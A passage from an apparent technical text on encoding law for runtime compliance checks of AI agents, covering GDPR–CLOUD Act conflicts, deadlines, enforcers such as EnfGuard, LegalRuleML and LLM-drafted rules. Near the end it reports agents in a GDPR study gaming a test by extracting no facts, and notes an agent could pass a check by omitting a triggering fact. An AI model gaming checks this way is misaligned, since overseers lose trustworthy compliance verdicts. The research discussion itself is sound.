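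Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Article 48 leaves other grounds for transfer open, so it does not ban disclosure completely. However, Article 44 forbids transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU unless they meet the GDPR's conditions. A company therefore needs both a ground for the transfer, such as an exception in Article 49, and a lawful basis for processing under Article 6.

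The warrant is not a "legal obligation" that provides that lawful basis, because the obligation must come from EU or national law. The exception for important public interests also covers only interests that EU or national law recognises. Another exception may apply in a particular case, such as some emergencies, but a lawyer has to decide whether it does.

The two duties can be encoded with labels for the legal systems:

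```
us-order:   warrant, company-controls-data       ⇒(US)  O disclose
eu-ban:     personal-data, recipient-outside-EU  ⇒(EU)  O not-disclose
eu-ground:  transfer-ground, lawful-basis        ⇒(EU)  P disclose

eu-ground > eu-ban
```

Article 48 has no separate rule, but the encoding reflects it because no rule labelled EU creates a duty to disclose from the warrant alone. If a lawyer finds a ground for the transfer and a lawful basis, the permission defeats the ban and the company can comply with both systems. Otherwise, US law requires a disclosure that EU law forbids.

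An engine that ignored the labels would prove neither duty, as in the commissioned evaluator example. With separate modules, the engine proves both duties without contradiction because each belongs to a different legal system, but the agent can fulfil only one of them.

The logic alone cannot resolve this conflict between the CLOUD Act and the GDPR. Choice-of-law rules don't help, because a US court will not apply the GDPR in place of the CLOUD Act, a German authority will not do the reverse, and no higher court has authority over both. Adding the rule "us-order > eu-ban" would adopt the American position, and reversing it would adopt the European one, but the encoder has no legal authority to choose. Weighing the penalties, as some methods for unsettled conflicts do, would compare the company's costs without settling which law prevails.

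The engine should refer the action to a human and attach both norms and the warrant's deadline. It can also rerun the check, changing one fact at a time, to find out what would remove the conflict. A valid ground and lawful basis would remove it, and so would the US court withdrawing the order. US authorities can also ask Germany for the emails under a mutual assistance treaty, and German authorities can then order the company to hand them over under German law. In the meantime, the agent should neither send nor delete the emails, because neither action can be undone.

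### Obeying the strictest law everywhere

A company can avoid much of this work by making its agent obey the strictest law everywhere. For children's consent, the agent would ask for a parent's authorisation whenever a user is under 16. That satisfies the age limits in Austria, France and Germany, and it settles the case of the French teenager and the Dutch company. The policy also works when two laws prohibit different actions, because the agent can refrain from both. It works for some duties too. If one country requires notice of a data breach within 72 hours and another within 30 days, notice within 72 hours satisfies both.

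This policy makes the agent refuse some lawful actions. A 14-year-old in Austria, for example, has to get a parent's consent although Austrian law does not require it. Applied to speech, the policy would let the most restrictive government decide what the agent may publish anywhere. It is also unnecessary where choice-of-law rules select a single law, as they usually do for contracts. Where several regulatory laws apply, complying with all of them is already a legal requirement.

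To apply the policy, the checker evaluates each applicable system separately and combines the results:

| First system | Second system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| forbids | forbids | refuse |
| forbids | permits | refuse |
| requires | permits | permit, and record the duty |
| requires | forbids | refer to a human |

In the last row, neither law is stricter. The seemingly cautious choice of refusing to disclose the German customer's emails violates the US order. The same problem arises when one country requires a company to keep records for five years and another requires it to delete them after two.

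Even two prohibitions can clash if one forbids obeying the other. US sanctions forbid foreign subsidiaries of American companies to trade with Cuba. A 1996 EU regulation, known as the blocking statute, forbids companies in the EU to comply with some of these sanctions. If a Cuban customer orders from such a subsidiary in Spain, an agent handling the order breaks US law by accepting it and EU law by refusing it because of the sanctions. The checker therefore has to record the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal.

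## Deadlines and continuing duties

A company that must report a data breach within 72 hours violates this duty by letting the time run out without reporting, rather than by any single action. To detect this, a checker needs a clock, a record of past events and a test for when each duty counts as violated.

### When a duty is violated

In *Reasoning for Legal AI*, Governatori and Rotolo classify duties by the time at which somebody has to fulfil them:

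- A punctual duty applies at a single moment. A bank that makes a wire transfer must send payment instructions to the receiving bank at the same time.
- An achievement duty requires something to happen at least once before a deadline. A customer must pay within seven days of receiving an invoice.
- A maintenance duty requires something to hold throughout a period. A customer who opens a bank account must keep a positive balance for 30 days. Most prohibitions work this way, because people must refrain from the act for as long as the prohibition is in force.

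Some duties also continue after a violation. Anyone who misses the deadline for a tax return still has to file it. Voting is compulsory in Australia, but that duty ends when the polls close, because a citizen who has not voted by then cannot vote later.

| Duty | Test for violation | Earliest report of a violation | Earliest report of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual, at time *t* | The required event is missing at *t* | at *t* | at *t* |
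| Achievement, from *s* to *e* | No event from *s* to *e* fulfils the duty | just after *e* | at the first event that fulfils it |
| Maintenance, from *s* to *e* | The required condition fails at least once from *s* to *e* | at the first failure | just after *e* |
| Surviving, with deadline *e* | No event up to *e* fulfils the duty, which then stays in force | just after *e* | at the first event that fulfils it, though a late one leaves the violation on record |

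A checker therefore needs the status "pending" as well as "fulfilled" and "violated", because an agent that has published nothing so far may still break the ban, and an agent that has not yet removed its results may still remove them before the deadline.

The encoder also has to decide what counts as meeting a deadline. Shams and colleagues allow for two versions, one in which the agent must start the required action in time and one in which it must also finish. If a removal starts a minute before the deadline and takes three minutes, the agent complies under the first version but not the second. A deadline can also be an event rather than a clock time. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan let a norm stay in force until the system reaches a state that the norm describes, such as the end of a project.

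In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, ending a duty requires a rule. An invoice, for example, creates a duty to pay that continues from one moment to the next, and a rule called a defeater ends it once the customer has paid. The defeater must rank above the rule that created the duty.

### The 24-hour clause

Suppose the agent publishes the test results without approval at 09:00 on Monday. Article 2 of the licence gives it 24 hours to take them down. In one version it removes them at 08:00 on Tuesday, and in the other at 10:00.

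| Time | Removal at 08:00 | Removal at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | ban violated, removal pending | ban violated, removal pending |
| Tuesday 08:00 | removal duty fulfilled, breach repaired, licence continues | removal pending |
| Just after Tuesday 09:00 | no change | removal duty violated, licence ended |
| Tuesday 10:00 | no change | results removed, licence still ended |

Between Monday and Tuesday, the engine has to store the time of publication, the fact that the licensor had not approved by then, the pending duty with its deadline, and the status of the licence. After a removal at 08:00, the engine can delete the pending duty, but it should keep the record that the agent violated the ban.

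The engine can report the violation of the ban at 09:00 on Monday, but it cannot report a violation of the removal duty until just after 09:00 on Tuesday. A checker that runs only when the agent proposes an action may report it even later, for example an hour late if the agent is idle until 10:00. If the agent proposes at 09:30 to evaluate the product again, the checker must process expired deadlines before it checks the proposal. Otherwise it will permit an evaluation under a licence that ended half an hour earlier.

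The licence leaves open whether the duty to remove the results continues after its deadline. If the encoder lets the duty lapse, a checker that blocks every action the rules do not permit will block the removal at 10:00, and the results will stay online. It is safer to encode the duty as continuing. This requires a separate rule, because the repair operator ⊗ creates no further duty after the last one in a chain.

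Clock changes can also alter the result. If the clocks go forward during the night, 24 hours after 09:00 is 10:00 the next day, and the later removal is just in time. The engine should store times in a standard that ignores summer time, and a lawyer should confirm that the clause means 24 elapsed hours.

### Suppressing actions and causing them

A checker that reviews single actions can block the publication on Monday, but it cannot make the agent remove the results on Tuesday. Even if it blocked every other action until the agent proposed the removal, the results could stay online.

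Researchers on runtime enforcement have studied this difference. An enforcer is software that monitors a running system and intervenes to make it comply with a policy. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) consider whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause each type of action. Their first example is a policy that an application may use personal data only after the person has consented. The enforcer can guarantee this if it can suppress the use of data, even if it can't cause any action.

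A duty to act is different because, as Hublet, Lima and colleagues point out in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, a policy of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. For Article 2, the enforcer must be able to stop unapproved publications or remove them. An enforcer that can do both is better protected against mistakes. If it lets a publication through on a forged approval and discovers the forgery an hour later, it can still remove the publication.

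Suppression is enough when the agent must fulfil a duty before doing something else. Article 23(1) of the EU AI Act, which Lawniczak cites as an example of a temporal duty, requires importers to verify that a high-risk system conforms to the Act before they place it on the market. A checker can stop the importer from placing the system on the market until the verification is on record. This does not force the importer to verify anything, but it prevents a breach because an unverified system cannot be placed on the market. Suppression is not enough for Article 2, because the removal deadline arrives whatever the agent does.

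In Hublet, Basin and Krstić's *Enforcing the GDPR*, the powers of the enforcer over a web application are as follows:

| Power | Actions |
|---|---|
| Suppress | using personal data for a given purpose |
| Cause | erasing data, correcting data, giving people access to their data, telling other companies about an erasure |
| Observe only | people's consent and requests, collecting data, sharing data, claiming a legal ground other than consent |

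In the last row, the enforcer lets an application use data without consent once the application has claimed another legal ground, but the enforcer cannot test that claim. This is the problem of incorrect facts again, and here the application benefits from having its claim accepted.

These powers depend on how developers build the application. An enforcer can suppress the use of data only if the application checks with it before each use, and it can cause an erasure only if the application provides a function for it. Developers must also make the system report the right events, which is the subject of *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* by Hublet, Basin and colleagues. With a legal expert's help, Kalinowski et al. (2025) listed 16 GDPR requirements that software can enforce and used the list to test three frameworks for web applications.

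Software between an AI agent and its tools can already suppress any tool call. To cause the removal of a post, the software also needs its own access to the website and must know which post. It should hide the post and keep a copy, in case the approval turns out to be genuine. The software cannot perform some other duties. For example, it can publish a finished report for a commissioned evaluator, but it cannot conduct an evaluation that the agent never started. In that case, it can only remind the agent, as AgenticRei does when it appends a duty to the result of a call, or alert a person while there is still time.

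### An enforcer that acts on its own initiative

An enforcer that only responds to events may miss a deadline, because a deadline can arrive without any event occurring. The enforcer in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) could suppress and cause actions, but only in response to something the system did. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) describe enforcers that also act proactively. These enforcers work out the required action from the policy, so nobody has to write a separate list of remedies.

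EnfGuard, which Hublet, Lima and colleagues released in 2025, combines proactive enforcement with a rich policy language. The language is metric first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "at some time in the past" and "within 24 hours" and can refer to individual people, files or posts. In a simplified notation, the removal duty is:

```
ALWAYS, for every post:
  publish(post) and not approved(post)
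    → WITHIN 24 HOURS remove(post)
```

EnfGuard would enforce it as follows.

1. When the system reports an unapproved publication, EnfGuard adds the removal of that post to its list of pending duties.
2. At each tick of the clock it reduces the time left. If the system reports that the agent has removed the post, the duty is fulfilled.
3. If no time is left and the post is still online, EnfGuard commands the system to remove it.

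In the researchers' example, event A occurs for item 1 at time 0, and B must follow for the same item within 30 time units. EnfGuard issues no command until time 30, when it causes B. The system would have produced a B at time 50, but that B would have been for item 2 and would not have counted.

Under the licence, EnfGuard would take the post down at 09:00 on Tuesday, so the late removal at 10:00 would not happen. Waiting until the last moment leaves the agent as much freedom as possible, but it could miss the deadline if the website is unreachable at 09:00. An encoder could reduce this risk by giving the enforcer an earlier deadline than the law does. An earlier deadline would also help under the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay". *Enforcing the GDPR* turns this into a limit of 30 days, but a company that always waited until day 30 could still break the law while satisfying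 the formula.

To measure delays, Hublet and colleagues replayed logs at increasing speed until EnfGuard could no longer keep up. One log contains 5,631 events from a year of a job application system. At 25.6 million times real speed, the rule on deletion requests caused a delay of 0.28 milliseconds on average and 2 milliseconds at most. A formula that combines the GDPR rules caused a delay of 0.87 milliseconds on average and 3 at most. Across 39 policies on an ordinary six-core desktop computer, each policy's longest delay was usually below 20 milliseconds. The worst was 392 milliseconds, for a fraud detection rule, and for one policy for a large distributed platform, EnfGuard could not keep up with the log at all. The measured delays are negligible for a duty with a 24-hour deadline, but they cover only EnfGuard's decision, and the system then needs time to carry out the deletion.

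A policy of this kind classifies each log as legal or illegal, which does not suit duties that follow a violation. If the encoder combines the ban on unapproved publishing and the removal duty in one policy, an unapproved publication makes the log permanently illegal, even if the agent later removes it. If the encoder enforces only the formula above, nothing stops the agent from publishing without approval. The two norms therefore need separate policies, with their results recorded separately.

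### Governatori's privacy act

Governatori has a more basic objection to temporal logic. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, considers linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to verify hardware and software. LTL describes a run, meaning a sequence of states, with operators such as ALWAYS (from now on) and EVENTUALLY (now or at some later time). The argument uses an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

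1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Medical information does not count as personal information under this act. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds together and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of collecting personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that second breach. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

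Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori's encoding is:

```
N1   not C  →  (not A) ⊗ B
N2   C  →  EVENTUALLY A
N3   ALWAYS not A  →  ALWAYS not D
N4   EVENTUALLY A  →  EVENTUALLY D
```

Here ⊗ is a version of the repair operator that applies to runs. N1 holds without a court order if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same time or later. The other lines express a prohibition as "always not" and a permission as "eventually". The permission is weak because "eventually A" is equivalent to "not always not A", the negation of the prohibition.

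In the company's run there is never a court order, A and D happen at the first moment, and B happens at the second. The encoding accepts it:

- N1 holds because B follows A.
- N2 holds because its condition, a court order, is false.
- N3 holds because its condition is false too, as A does happen.
- N4 holds because both A and D happen.

All four formulas are true, so the encoding classifies the company as compliant.

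The evaluation licence has the same structure. Here A stands for publishing the results, B for removing them, C for the licensor's approval, and D for publishing comments. The encoding treats an agent as compliant if it publishes results and comments without approval and later removes only the results.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. A permission to collect information does not mean that somebody will collect it. Under N2, a company that obtains a court order and never uses it would be in breach. They classify the runs directly instead:

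```
Fully compliant:
  ALWAYS (C or (not A and not D))

Weakly compliant:
  EVENTUALLY (not C and A)
  and ALWAYS ((not C and A) → EVENTUALLY B)
  and ALWAYS (not C → not D)

Violating:
  EVENTUALLY (not C and (D or (A and not EVENTUALLY B)))
```

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three descriptions. The company's run is violating because D happens without a court order. LTL can therefore distinguish legal runs from illegal ones in this example, so the broad claim that it cannot represent norms is wrong.

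Governatori had partly anticipated the reply, conceding in the 2014 paper that it refutes only one encoding and that somebody could first sort the runs into legal and illegal ones and then write formulas to match. Governatori considers this useless, since people must do the legal reasoning before the logic can start. That overstates the problem, because the formulas, once written, can check millions of runs. But Governatori is right that people must do the legal reasoning first. Section 3 of the act depends on a permission, which none of the three formulas contains. Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand that only a court order gives permission to collect personal information, and wrote C in place of the permission.

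Suppose the legislature now allows hospitals to collect personal information in emergencies. In defeasible deontic logic, the encoder adds one permission and one priority, and the permission to collect medical information follows. In the LTL version, the encoder must change every formula that contains C. EnfGuard supports named definitions such as "may collect = court order or emergency", which reduce this to one edit. The encoder must still work out which permission prevails over which ban before writing the definition.

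Richer temporal logics do not remove that work. Alechina, Dastani and Logan's survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a journal issue edited by Serena Villata, covers ways to specify norms as conditions on states, actions or patterns over time. Some use branching-time logics, which can express that the agent publishes in one possible future but not in another. This is closer to permission than "eventually", because it does not require the agent to publish. But it describes what the agent is able to do, which often includes breaking the law. The encoder could mark some futures as legal and call an act permitted if it occurs in at least one of them. Governatori conjectures that the paradox then returns, because a future with a repaired violation also counts as legal, so the violation would count as permitted.

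One of the three formulas, "not eventually B", also cannot work at runtime as written. It means that the company never destroys the information, which no finite log can establish. Alechina and colleagues note that a real norm would set a time limit, which metric temporal logic can express.

The two approaches work best together. At each event, a deontic engine can determine which duties and permissions are in force and which prevail when they conflict. A temporal monitor can then track each duty until the agent fulfils it or the deadline passes.

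### Which version of the law applied

Norms also change. Robaldo observes that a norm is usually in force for a particular period, that compliance must be judged against that period, and that builders of automated legal reasoners have somewhat neglected time. Each norm therefore needs a start date and, after a repeal, an end date. The encoder should keep repealed norms, because an auditor may have to judge an action from last year under last year's law.

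The start date may differ from the date a statute comes into force. For example, the EU AI Act's prohibitions on certain AI practices applied only from February 2025, six months after the Act came into force. A checker that used the earlier date would have reported violations of prohibitions that did not yet apply.

A rule can also change while a deadline is running. Suppose the parties to the licence shorten the time for removal from 24 hours to 12, with effect from midnight at the end of Monday, and the agent published at 09:00 that morning. An engine that replaces the old rule and recomputes the deadline gets 21:00 on Monday, three hours before the new rule took effect, and so reports a violation that the agent had no chance to avoid. If the engine instead stores the deadline when the duty arises, the agent keeps its 24 hours. Storing the deadline is a sensible default, but if the amendment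 contains its own rule for pending cases, that rule prevails.

In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, a rule that newly applies prevails over a duty that continues from an earlier time. If one rule requires an agent to keep a file from hour 10 to hour 15, and another requires it to delete the file from hour 12, the duty to keep the file ends after hour 11. This is the right result if the second rule amends the first, but the wrong one if the first is a court order to preserve evidence and the second is an old company clean-up policy triggered later. The engine should therefore store both the date a norm was enacted and the time its conditions were met.

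An auditor sometimes needs two versions of the law to assess one action. Criminal statutes generally do not apply to acts committed before they took effect, but in the EU and many other places an offender benefits if a later law sets a lighter penalty. The log should record which version of each norm produced a verdict, so that the auditor can reproduce the verdict and compare it with the result under the later law.

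## Encoding real legislation: LegalRuleML and the GDPR

A checker needs each encoded norm to include its condition and conclusion, the article it comes from, the legal system it belongs to, the period when it was in force, the norms it overrides and the duties that repair a breach of it. Reasoners store some of this, each in its own notation. LegalRuleML is a common file format for all of it. OASIS, a consortium that publishes open data standards, developed it as an extension of RuleML, a general rule format that has no elements for obligations or permissions.

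Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, divide a LegalRuleML document into three parts. The metadata describe the legal sources, their authorities, jurisdictions and dates. The statements contain the rules. The context connects the two, because the same rule may need a different reading in another country or period. The main elements, applied to the evaluation licence, are:

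| Purpose | Element | Use in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic effect | Obligation, Permission, Prohibition, Right | the ban on publishing is a Prohibition |
| Type of norm | PrescriptiveStatement (regulative), ConstitutiveStatement | the ban is prescriptive; "a blog post counts as publishing" is constitutive |
| Overriding | OverrideStatement | approval prevails over the ban |
| Repair | PenaltyStatement, ReparationStatement | removal repairs an unapproved publication |
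| Origin | Authority, Jurisdiction | the contract and the law that governs it |
| Time | TemporalCharacteristics | the period in which each article is in force |
| Competing readings | Alternatives | Article 4 with and without priority over Article 2 |

The last element is useful for the case of an evaluator who was commissioned but has no approval. One encoding can give priority to the duty to publish, another can require approval in every case, and the file records that both interpret the same articles.

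The ban in Article 2 and the priority of approval look like this:

```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="ban">
  <ruleml:Rule>
    <ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:Atom>
        <ruleml:Rel iri=":licensee"/> <ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
      </ruleml:Atom>
    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:Prohibition>
        <ruleml:Atom>
          <ruleml:Rel iri=":publishResults"/> <ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
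        </ruleml:Atom>
      </lrml:Prohibition>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

<lrml:OverrideStatement>
  <lrml:Override over="#approval" under="#ban"/>
</lrml:OverrideStatement>
```

The permission labelled "approval" needs a statement of the same length, and the duty to remove the results needs two more. Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) expressed the whole article in three lines. LegalRuleML also has no reasoning engine, so other software must translate a file like this into a logic that has one before it can be used to reach a verdict.

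### Translation into defeasible logic

Lam and Hashmi wrote such a translation for SPINdle, the theorem prover used in the Pac-Man experiments. The target is modal defeasible logic, a close relative of DDL. The translation works statement by statement:

- A factual statement becomes a fact.
- A constitutive statement becomes a strict rule, unless the file specifies another strength.
- A prescriptive statement becomes a defeasible rule, again unless the file specifies otherwise.
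- An override statement becomes a pair in the superiority relation.
- A penalty becomes the next duty in the ⊗ chain of the norm it repairs.

In the sample contract, a buyer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay it with 5% interest, or else with 6.5% interest. The translation joins these three duties in one chain.

Lam and Hashmi tried the software on the 2016 Australian code for telephone companies. It turned 6 constitutive statements into 6 strict rules, 78 prescriptive statements into 78 defeasible rules, and 10 override statements into 10 priorities. The tests measured time and memory but did not check whether the resulting rules give the right legal answers.

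Two features of the translation could lead to wrong answers. First, a constitutive statement translated as a strict rule allows no exceptions, but legal definitions often have them, so an encoder should mark most constitutive statements as defeasible. The second feature affects norms that apply only after another norm is violated. If the file refers to a particular duty, the translation correctly checks that the duty is in force and unfulfilled. But if the file refers to a whole rule, the translation also treats the rule as violated when its conditions do not hold, so a licensee without a commission would count as having violated the duty of commissioned evaluators to publish.

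The translation into SPINdle drops the metadata. Lam and Hashmi note that a file exported from SPINdle back into LegalRuleML lacks them, along with the elements that refer to violation and compliance. Because the engine cannot use jurisdictions or dates, other software has to use the metadata first to select the norms that applied to the action at the time, and translate only those. The translation keeps the statements' labels as rule names, so a reader of the log can still trace a verdict back to its article.

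### 966 formulae without a reasoner

Robaldo and several co-authors published the DAPRECO knowledge base in 2020. It contains 966 formulae for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Robaldo knows of no larger public collection of legal norms in first-order logic. The formulae are written in a version of input/output logic, which pairs conditions with obligations. They show what a logic must be able to express to cover the GDPR, but no checker can run them because nobody has built a reasoner for this version.

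The version is "reified", which means that it treats each action as an object with properties of its own. In a logic without such objects, an obligation operator applies to a whole formula, and this causes trouble when the formula also describes people and things. Suppose Ann is a licensee with a commission, and an encoder translates "the licensee must publish the results" word for word:

```
1. O(licensee(Ann) and publish(Ann, results))     encoding
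2. (licensee(Ann) and publish(Ann, results))
     → licensee(Ann)                              theorem
3. O licensee(Ann)                                from 1 and 2,

consequence rule
```

Ann now has a duty to be a licensee, and she would violate it by giving up the licence. The encoder can avoid this by moving "licensee" into the condition of the norm. That doesn't work if the description concerns something the norm has not yet identified. For example, if a duty to notify some authority is written as "it is obligatory that there is an authority and Ann notifies it", it implies a duty that there be an authority.

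Robaldo's *Deontic Logic Reified* marks only the action as obligatory:

```
Obligatory(e)   Publish(e)   has-agent(e, Ann)
has-object(e, results)       Licensee(Ann)
```

Here *e* is the publication that Ann is obliged to make. Her status as a licensee is an ordinary fact, and no rule turns it into a duty.

### How the executable version works

One of Robaldo's examples is a duty to pay rent. The system checks it with three kinds of rule, all written in SPARQL, the query language for linked data.

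1. A regulative rule finds everyone who owes rent and creates an obligatory payment for each of them, with the person as agent and the rent as object.
2. A constitutive rule adds what counts as paying. If Bill gives the landlord an amount equal to the rent, the rule adds a real payment by Bill.
3. A compliance rule compares real actions with obligatory ones. A real action complies if it has the same type and the same value for every property that the obligatory action has. It may have further properties, so paying by card at 3:15 pm also complies.

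A small Java program applies the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. Each rule that creates a duty first checks whether that duty already exists, since otherwise the program would create copies of it forever.

Comparing values works only if names are consistent. In the printed version of the example, the first rule gives the obligatory payment the object "rent", but Bill's actual payment has the object "r", so the system would not match his payment to the obligation. The mistake is easy to fix, but a similar one in a rulebook with hundreds of norms could produce false violations for a long time.

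Robaldo translated the DAPRECO formulae for chapter II of the GDPR, which contains the principles of data processing, the lawful grounds for it and the conditions for consent, including children's consent. For this translation, an earlier version of the logic lacked only a way to represent exceptions and time. Robaldo considers the chapter representative of the variety in the whole DAPRECO collection, but it covers 7 of the GDPR's 99 articles. People's rights to access and erase their data, most duties of companies and the rules on transfers abroad are in other chapters. The new version of the logic leaves out Robaldo and Pozzato's rules for labelling conflicts.

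Robaldo validated the formulae with a generate-and-test method, then ran them on sample data. Such a method generates cases systematically and checks the result for each. For the licence's ban on publishing, it could generate eight cases, one for each combination of whether there was approval, whether there was a commission, and whether anything was published. Such testing can reveal a forgotten exception or a misspelt name, but not a misreading of the law if the expected results come from the same reading as the formulae.

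Robaldo leaves quantifiers for future work, but encoding a duty to pay at least £10 requires them. If the encoder gives the obligatory payment the value £10, a payment of £12 does not comply under the rule above because its value is different. If the encoder leaves the amount out, a payment of £1 complies. An amount in the condition of a norm causes no difficulty, as in Robaldo's waiver for medicines above £50. Duties that combine several actions with "and" or "or" also need further work, since the translation handles only a few simple ones by ad hoc means.

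### Two hours a page

Encoding by hand is slow. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) timed 14 people who translated seven passages of Italian criminal and private law into DDL for a reasoner called Houdini. The researchers chose DDL over LegalRuleML because it is shorter and easier to read. Participants took about four seconds per character on average, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters, and ranged from 54 minutes to just under three hours per page. (The article gives the maximum as almost four hours, but its own figure of 5.91 seconds per character works out at 2 hours 57 minutes.) Those who rated their knowledge of the law more highly were only slightly faster. Horner and colleagues report a similar rate from large projects, where an experienced coder manages four to five pages a day and burnout is a serious concern.

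At this rate, the Italian Criminal Code, with 832 articles, would take 485 hours to encode. Cristani and colleagues estimate a total of 2,813 hours, with more than four fifths of that time spent finding realistic test cases, encoding them and running them.

The researchers found errors in 6% of the test cases, but their conclusion that legal coding is a reliable process is too optimistic. Thirty people attended the training workshop, and only the 14 who then coded a trial text correctly took part. The same people encoded both the laws and the test cases, which made mismatches less likely. The researchers expect a higher error rate if different people do the two jobs.

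Their own example also contains errors that a test case does not reveal. Article 575 punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, or with life if the killer used poison or planned the act. One participant's translation, in the notation used here and without the rule on planning, was:

```
                  ⇒ O (not-death ⊗ basic-punishment)
basic-punishment  ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years
poison            ⇒ O (not-death ⊗ life-imprisonment)
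```

The second line fixes the prison sentence at 21 years, although the article sets only a minimum. For a poisoner, the engine derives both the basic punishment and life imprisonment, because no priority removes the first. The operator ⊗ also makes prison a repair of the killing, because the workshop's guidelines recommend a repair chain wherever the law attaches a punishment. In the test case, Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after years of abuse. The test passes because the engine derives the expected answer, that Mario must go to prison for life.

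Even that answer was controversial. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainability by design*, a longer version of the article, that one participant saw the abuse as provocation, a mitigating circumstance that could offset the use of poison but probably not the planning. The disagreement was about the law, so it would have arisen in any notation.

Experienced coders also encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in DDL. About 3% of their rules had the same meaning when they worked independently, and between 26% and 53% did after they had agreed on a list of terms. Horner and colleagues add that only a court can give an authoritative reading of a provision, and only when somebody has disputed that provision before it. There is therefore often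 no single correct encoding against which to score a person or a program.

### Rules drafted by language models

Language models could shorten the work by writing a first draft. Horner and colleagues' study of the Australian telephone code compared eight models. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to invent cases under the GDPR and write rules and facts for them, and four others to score the results. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology, a Thai university, into constraints on linked data. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) translated German traffic rules into Prolog.

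| Text | Model | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone code, 22 passages | Eight, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: 36 of its 45 rules matched | 52 rules written by experts |
| GDPR | Not named | 400 cases scored above 70 out of 100 with the four checking agents | Six people examined 120 cases; a legal expert reviewed their judgements |
| University policies, 443 rules | Mistral 7B | 86.9% correctly labelled as obligation, permission or prohibition; 79.2% turned into logical formulae | Human labels for every rule; three people labelled a sample of 50 sentences |
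| 20 traffic rules | GPT-4.1 | 15 correct with the best prompt, 12 and 11 with two others | Syntax, meaning and completeness |

In the first row, the model had extra training on 44 other passages of the code. It matched 36 of the experts' 52 rules, so 16 had no full counterpart in the draft. Horner and colleagues point out that some drafted rules without a counterpart were legally sound but more detailed. In the second row, the 120 cases were the ones the annotators found least ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of them were correct, so their study shows which errors occur but not how often.

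Every norm in the telephone code was labelled with the correct type. In the university's rules, Mistral turned 22 of 75 permissions into obligations. On 200 clauses from leases, its average score for the three types fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leases often grant a permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as the sign of an obligation. The same mistake in the evaluation licence would make an agent publish results that the licensee was free to keep private.

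Names caused more trouble. For the permission to close a complaint, the models wrote a condition such as "clause 8.2.1.c complied", but none of the rules they drafted for that clause established it, so the permission could never apply on that ground. They also used several different names for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days. When Horner and colleagues supplied a list of the names already in use, the models reused those names where they did not belong.

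Kaewsawee and colleagues had more success with a fixed vocabulary. Their software makes the model choose from a list of approved terms and then corrects small deviations. On 15 sentences from the GDPR, the number of correct property names rose from 1 to 11. Showing the model only the ten terms most similar to each sentence gave 9 correct names, but with so few sentences, the difference between 9 and 11 could be chance. Someone must still compile the vocabulary for each area of law.

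These drafts mostly lack priorities between rules. Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because the code contains few cases of it, but without it, the ban on closing complaints and the permissions to close them cancel each other out. PolicyKG records 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, but only as notes that its constraints do not use. A person therefore still has to add the priorities that resolve conflicts.

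The most serious mistakes in the GDPR study concern the scope of a rule. In one case, a steel company hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators, and the provider may process their health data under an exception for occupational medicine. The drafted rules applied the exception to the whole programme, so they also allowed the company's personnel department to use the workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The law requires a separate justification for each organisation and purpose. In another case, the rules made proof of identity a condition for having the right to a copy of one's data. They therefore gave no right to a person whose identity the company had not yet checked, although the law only allows the company to delay the copy. The rules in both cases are valid and run without errors, and the four checking agents did not catch the mistakes.

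Zin and colleagues address a different source of error, the background knowledge that a rule leaves unstated. Their best prompt makes the model describe the road scene before it writes any logic. For a ban on overtaking across a solid white line, the model first adds that the line separates two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. This prompt produced three more correct translations than the next best one, but with only 20 rules, that difference could also be chance. Either way, a lawyer must approve the added background, as with the two rules that encoders had to add to the evaluation licence.

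GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B are old models by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even a better model could not settle a legal question on which experienced coders disagree. Language models are therefore most useful for producing drafts and alternative readings for a lawyer to compare with the statute, one norm at a time.

In the GDPR study, agents also manipulated the test. When the expected answer was "false", the agent that extracted the facts sometimes extracted none, so no rule applied and the result was "false". An agent could pass a runtime check in the same way by leaving out the fact that triggers a prohibition, so the facts should come from software that the agent does not control.

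## How fast the logics can be evaluated

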